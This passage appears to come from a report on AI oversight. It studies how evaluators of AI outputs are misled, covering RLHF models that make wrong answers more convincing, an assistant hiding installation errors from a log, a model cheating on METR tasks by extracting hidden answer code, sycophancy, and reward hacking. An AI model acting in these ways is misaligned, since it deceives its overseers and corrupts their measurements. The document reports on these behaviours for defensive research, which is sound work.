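Debate may be more useful during training. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge and its verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell after an early peak. With a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Staying near the peak matters more than the higher peak, because developers who can't check answers wouldn't know when to stop training. No people judged these debates, so the experiment can't show whether human verdicts would work as well.

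### A better-informed judge or a more persuaded one

Help can change a verdict in two ways. The judge may learn something relevant, such as where the antibody result is, or may just go along with the more persuasive side. Both look the same when the persuasive side is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) uses a measure that distinguishes them when the experimenters know the answer:

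bits gained = log2(final probability given to the correct answer / initial probability)

A judge who starts at 50% confidence in the correct answer gains 0.85 bits by moving to 90% and loses 2.32 bits by moving to 10%. If a consultant argues for the correct answer half of the time and always persuades the judge to put 90% on whatever it defends, the judge loses 0.74 bits on average, but would lose nothing by ignoring the consultant.

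Khan and colleagues found signs of both effects. Their AI judge became less accurate when they selected a lone consultant's arguments for persuasiveness, because persuasion helped the consultant more when it was defending the wrong answer. Selecting the arguments of two opposing debaters in the same way made the judge more accurate. The debater with the right answer gained more from the selection, which supports the idea that arguing for the truth is easier when an opponent can attack falsehoods.

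People may be easy to persuade too. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change others' views on British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 top debaters, who had each reached at least the semifinals of a big international contest. They moved people's views 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more. Most of the effect had faded months later, but a judge could have given a verdict before then.

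The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they wrote more. Their messages averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, they were no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

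These were policy questions without a correct answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. The conversations also had only one persuader. Supporters of debate can reply that an opponent would have exposed the false claims and matched the volume of true ones. Khan and colleagues' results support that reply, at least when the judge can verify quotations. When they removed the quotations, accuracy fell because lying became easier.

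In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B debated 20 experienced human debaters in 100 formal debates and won 51.2% of them, which is almost no advantage. But the model was older than those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and the raters scored the debating rather than reporting whether they had changed their minds, so the result doesn't show that having a human opponent made the difference.

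Adding an opponent isn't enough to protect the judge if both sides can exploit the same weakness. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, the AI judge favoured longer criticisms, so the critic learned to write more and soon won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. The clinic should therefore give both sides the same short limit, have them point to evidence that the specialist can check, and test the debates on cases where the persuasive answer is wrong.

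### What the help costs in human time

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in over 1,000 hours, so each judgement took at least nine minutes on average across all their methods. Reading a story of that length takes 15 to 30 minutes, and people who can read the text get about 89% of such questions right. A debate gave people nearly the same accuracy in perhaps half the time. People were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds, so the clinic could skip the questioning and give people a finished transcript to save time.

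Carro and colleagues used debates of at most about 600 words, which take two or three minutes to read. Some groups of judges then discussed the question for 3 to 10 minutes with a coordinator. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after. When separate verdicts were combined, with more weight given to confident judges, group accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. This took no time beyond that needed to give the verdicts.

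The savings depend on whether the help replaces reading or adds to it. Suppose a specialist needs 10 minutes to judge an explanation and is right 80% of the time on a balanced question. Her verdict carries 0.28 bits. If a critique takes two extra minutes and raises her accuracy to 88%, the verdict carries 0.47 bits, which is 69% more information for 20% more time. If she instead needs six extra minutes with a debate to reach the same accuracy, she provides about as much information per minute as without help. The clinic would then gain little from debates when measuring the system, but might still want them before approving a treatment, when the accuracy of each verdict matters more than the number of verdicts per hour.

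## Checking whether a "yes" can be trusted

A specialist makes both random and systematic mistakes, with or without an AI critic. She might misread a number on one record and get the next one right, or she might approve every explanation that leaves out an antibody test because she never looks for one. Collecting more answers averages out the random mistakes but not the systematic ones, so the clinic becomes more confident in the wrong result.

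Suppose a specialist approves 95% of good explanations and 70% of bad ones. The 70% is her false-yes rate. If half of the explanations are bad, she says "yes" to 82.5% of them, and each answer carries

H(0.825) − (H(0.95) + H(0.70)) / 2 = 0.669 − 0.584 = 0.085 bits

A "yes" raises the chance that an explanation is good from 50% to only 58%. A "no" is rarer but more informative for the clinic, since it lowers the chance to 14%.

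If five such specialists make independent mistakes, going by their majority makes things worse, because the majority approves 84% of the bad explanations. If the clinic instead required all five to say "yes", it would approve only 17% of the bad ones and 77% of the good ones. But if all five overlook the same faults, they still approve 70% of the bad ones under either rule.

More verdicts don't help either. After 10,000 of them, the approval rate would still be about 82.5%, even though the system is right only half the time.

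### Correcting the approval rate

If the clinic knows how often its specialists approve good and bad outputs, it can work back to the share that are really good:

true rate = (observed yes rate − false-yes rate) / (true-yes rate − false-yes rate)

The true-yes rate is the share of good outputs that reviewers approve. In the example, the formula gives (0.825 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 50%, which is the correct share of good outputs. The table shows the result if the clinic slightly misestimates the false-yes rate.

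| False-yes rate the clinic assumes | Estimated share of good explanations |
|---|---|
| 60% | 64% |
| 65% | 58% |
| 70% (correct) | 50% |
| 75% | 38% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 85% | −25% |

The estimate is this sensitive because the specialist says "yes" to good and bad explanations at such similar rates. If her false-yes rate were 10%, misjudging that rate by five points would shift the estimate by only about three points.

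The correction also assumes a constant false-yes rate, but this rate can change with the system, what the evaluator can see, and how many questions she has already answered.

### Training against approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured how RLHF changes the false-yes rate. People judged a model's outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which version they were seeing. Some had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, and were also shown an argument for the answer. Others had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

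The researchers trained models on three rewards. For questions about a text, they used one reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and another fitted to general chatbot comparisons. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Reward | Rise in approval | False-yes rate before | False-yes rate after | Evaluators who made more errors |
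|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Chatbot comparisons | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Easiest program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The models barely became more accurate with training. People approved more of their outputs mainly because the wrong ones had become more convincing. Most evaluators got worse at judging outputs, so hiring more of them wouldn't have solved the problem. They also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the decline.

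The trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about seven billion parameters and the time limits were short, so the exact increases may not apply to current systems or to evaluators with more time.

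Later evidence supports this. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In one set of tests, it also substantially increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when biased preference data distort a reward model enough to change the trained model's behaviour.

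A product can fail this way too. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update after users complained that the model had become too flattering. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in a trial had rated it positively. OpenAI's trials also count thumbs-up clicks, so users who liked flattery could influence both the training and the test that should have caught the problem. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once, and its early assessment was that the combination may have been to blame.

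### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

An attentive evaluator can still approve bad work if she can't see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that installs software while the evaluator sees only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message, but the assistant can add an instruction that discards such messages. If the log then contains nothing about the installation, the evaluator can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried.

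An example with invented numbers shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a working installation is worth 6 points, no attempt 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, which is worse because the user doesn't know to fix it. Half of all attempts fail. An evaluator who sees nothing wrong in the log thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, so she scores that risk as 0.1 × −6 = −0.6.

| What the assistant does | Real average value | Average score from the evaluator |
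|---|---|---|
| Tries, and leaves errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries, and hides errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on her scores therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, and with more of her scores it would learn this more reliably. Leaving errors visible would score higher only if she thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example from Lang and colleagues, a successful installation leaves no message and the evaluator doubts that it happened, so the assistant learns to produce a long log that she would rather not read. Suppose the evaluator always sees the same thing when the same thing happens. Lang and colleagues prove that a system that training favours but that isn't really the best must then lead people to overestimate its work more than the best system would, sacrifice real performance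 to stop them underestimating it, or do both.

Developers could try to account for the evaluator's beliefs when they interpret her answers. This led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But developers would have to know those beliefs, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so even unlimited comparisons can't show how much the evaluator would mind the errors being discarded. The clinic would do better to show its specialists what they are missing, such as which pages of the record the system read.

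### Routine approval

People also stop checking when nearly every request is harmless. Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, often ask permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests, so each reply can carry at most H(0.97) = 0.19 bits of information. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so a reply to a plan can carry up to 0.96 bits.

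Most commands are probably safe, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research vendor plant one clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected it, so their false-yes rate was 86.4%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

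Each reply then carries far less information than the ceiling. If one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, a reply carries on average about 0.0015 bits of information about whether the command is dangerous.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing most of these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline over a session is a good reason to ask fewer questions. The clinic could ask a specialist to approve a treatment plan once instead of approving every prescription and test in it.

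### A pass that hides how the system achieved it

Sometimes a "yes" is correct but is weak evidence of what the system can do. Suppose the clinic's system diagnoses patient 417 by reading a billing code that another doctor entered after working out the cause. Its answer is right, but it couldn't diagnose a new patient that way.

METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

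| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, even though they are all based on the same attempts by the model. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. Counting the cheating attempts as failures is safer if the question is whether the model solved the task as intended, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

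Training on passes may encourage cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. This result is suggestive, but the test covered one family of models and one set of tasks. The survey recommends that developers report whether a model could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. The clinic could remove the billing codes and run its system again.

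### Five checks, in order

The clinic can start by planting explanations with known faults among the ordinary ones. This detects inattention and gives a first estimate of the false-yes rate. With 100 planted faults and a false-yes rate of 70%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. The test can be done without causing harm, as when Anthropic's vendor changed only the text that testers saw, not the command that ran. The clinic also has to keep planted explanations away from patients and out of the training data.

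The check should also include explanations known to be good, because specialists who reject everything would catch every fault. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), about automated evaluators at the education company MagicSchool, warns that most alarms are false when real failures are rare. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about ten false alarms for each real failure. MagicSchool made its evaluators less sensitive and used a pool of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases. A pool like that can't show how the evaluators handle subtler faults or ones nobody thought to include.

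Next, the clinic should measure the false-yes rate separately for each type of fault. Suppose specialists approve 10% of explanations with a wrong dose and 90% of those that leave out a test result. If the two faults are equally common, the overall false-yes rate is 50%. Training on the specialists' approvals would remove most wrong doses but few omissions, so the overall rate would climb towards 90% even if the specialists judged exactly as before. The clinic therefore has to repeat the measurement for each new version of the system, using faults that version makes.

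One way to find those faults is to copy the approach in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), which studies maths solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. An AI model drafted a list of fault types from 680 solutions. Four people with advanced mathematical training then checked every solution, answering "other" if no type fitted, and the researchers used those cases to improve the list. Measuring each type separately shows which faults specialists miss, but the estimates for rare types are uncertain. With 20 examples of a fault, the standard error can reach 11 percentage points.

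The third check is to have someone judge a random sample again, with plenty of time and without seeing the first verdict. The sample must include both "yes" and "no" replies, or the clinic can't calculate the false-yes rate. This check detects mistakes caused by haste, including types of fault that nobody planted. It also detects mistakes caused by missing evidence if the second judge gets the full record and a log of what the system did.

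Re-judging a random sample accurately can measure accuracy better than correcting the quick verdicts. In the example with a 70% false-yes rate, correcting 400 quick verdicts using tests on 100 good and 100 bad explanations gives an estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Accurate verdicts on 100 random explanations give an estimate with a standard error of 5 points.

But careful judges can share the first specialist's blind spots. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check their own model may be misled just as their evaluators were. Where possible, the clinic should compare some verdicts with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the explanation, such as a later biopsy.

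Fourth, the clinic should let specialists answer "cannot tell". This identifies cases where they lack time, knowledge or evidence and would otherwise guess. Specialists also need a reason to choose that answer. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people judging programs from choosing "unsure", so they paid $9 for being certain and right, $1 for being certain and wrong, and $2 for being unsure. Someone with no idea would have earned $5 on average by guessing and claiming to be certain.

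The clinic should send these cases for longer review. If it drops them, its accuracy estimate will cover only cases that are easy to judge. For training, an unexplained gap shouldn't score better than a visible failure, or the system may learn to leave gaps. Offering "cannot tell" as an answer doesn't help when people are confidently wrong. On the questions about texts, Wen and colleagues' evaluators marked more wrong answers as correct with full confidence after the model went through RLHF.

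Finally, the clinic can ask the specialist to give her reason for each approval in a random sample. She shouldn't know in advance which approvals are in the sample, or she may read those more carefully. Her reason may show that she didn't read the record or relied on something false. One of Wen and colleagues' evaluators supported an answer with statistics that the model had made up. Reasons can also mislead, because people can invent a sensible one after a careless decision, and a good reason for approving one part doesn't show that the rest is sound.

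### Finding biased labels after the fact

A developer who already has thousands of comparisons can't afford to judge them all again. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, look for the ones most likely to have done harm. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The method has four steps:

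1. Train a reward model on all the comparisons.
2. Collect a small set of trusted comparisons that are free of the suspected bias. To find a bias towards long answers, for example, use pairs in which the better answer is short.
3. For each training comparison, estimate whether giving it more weight would raise or lower the reward model's error on the trusted set.
4. Re-judge the comparisons that would raise the error most.

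Min and colleagues tested this on 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers and, in a separate test, 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. In the length test, a randomly chosen reversed label had an 80% chance of getting a worse score than a randomly chosen unreversed one. In the sycophancy test, the chance was 71%. Guessing would give 50%, and other scoring methods reached about 60%.

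They then looked for length bias in the original dataset, without reversing anything. People checked the 100 comparisons with the worst scores and 100 random ones.

| Comparisons | Wrong label | Right label | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the worst scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

Re-judging the flagged labels therefore finds more than three times as many mistakes for the same amount of work. Reversing all the flagged labels automatically would be risky, because it would correct 47 labels but introduce 38 new errors.

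As few as 50 trusted comparisons were enough to detect the bias, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took the trusted comparisons from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The developer also has to suspect a particular bias before choosing the trusted set. If the experts who label that set share the bias, the method will treat the biased labels as good.
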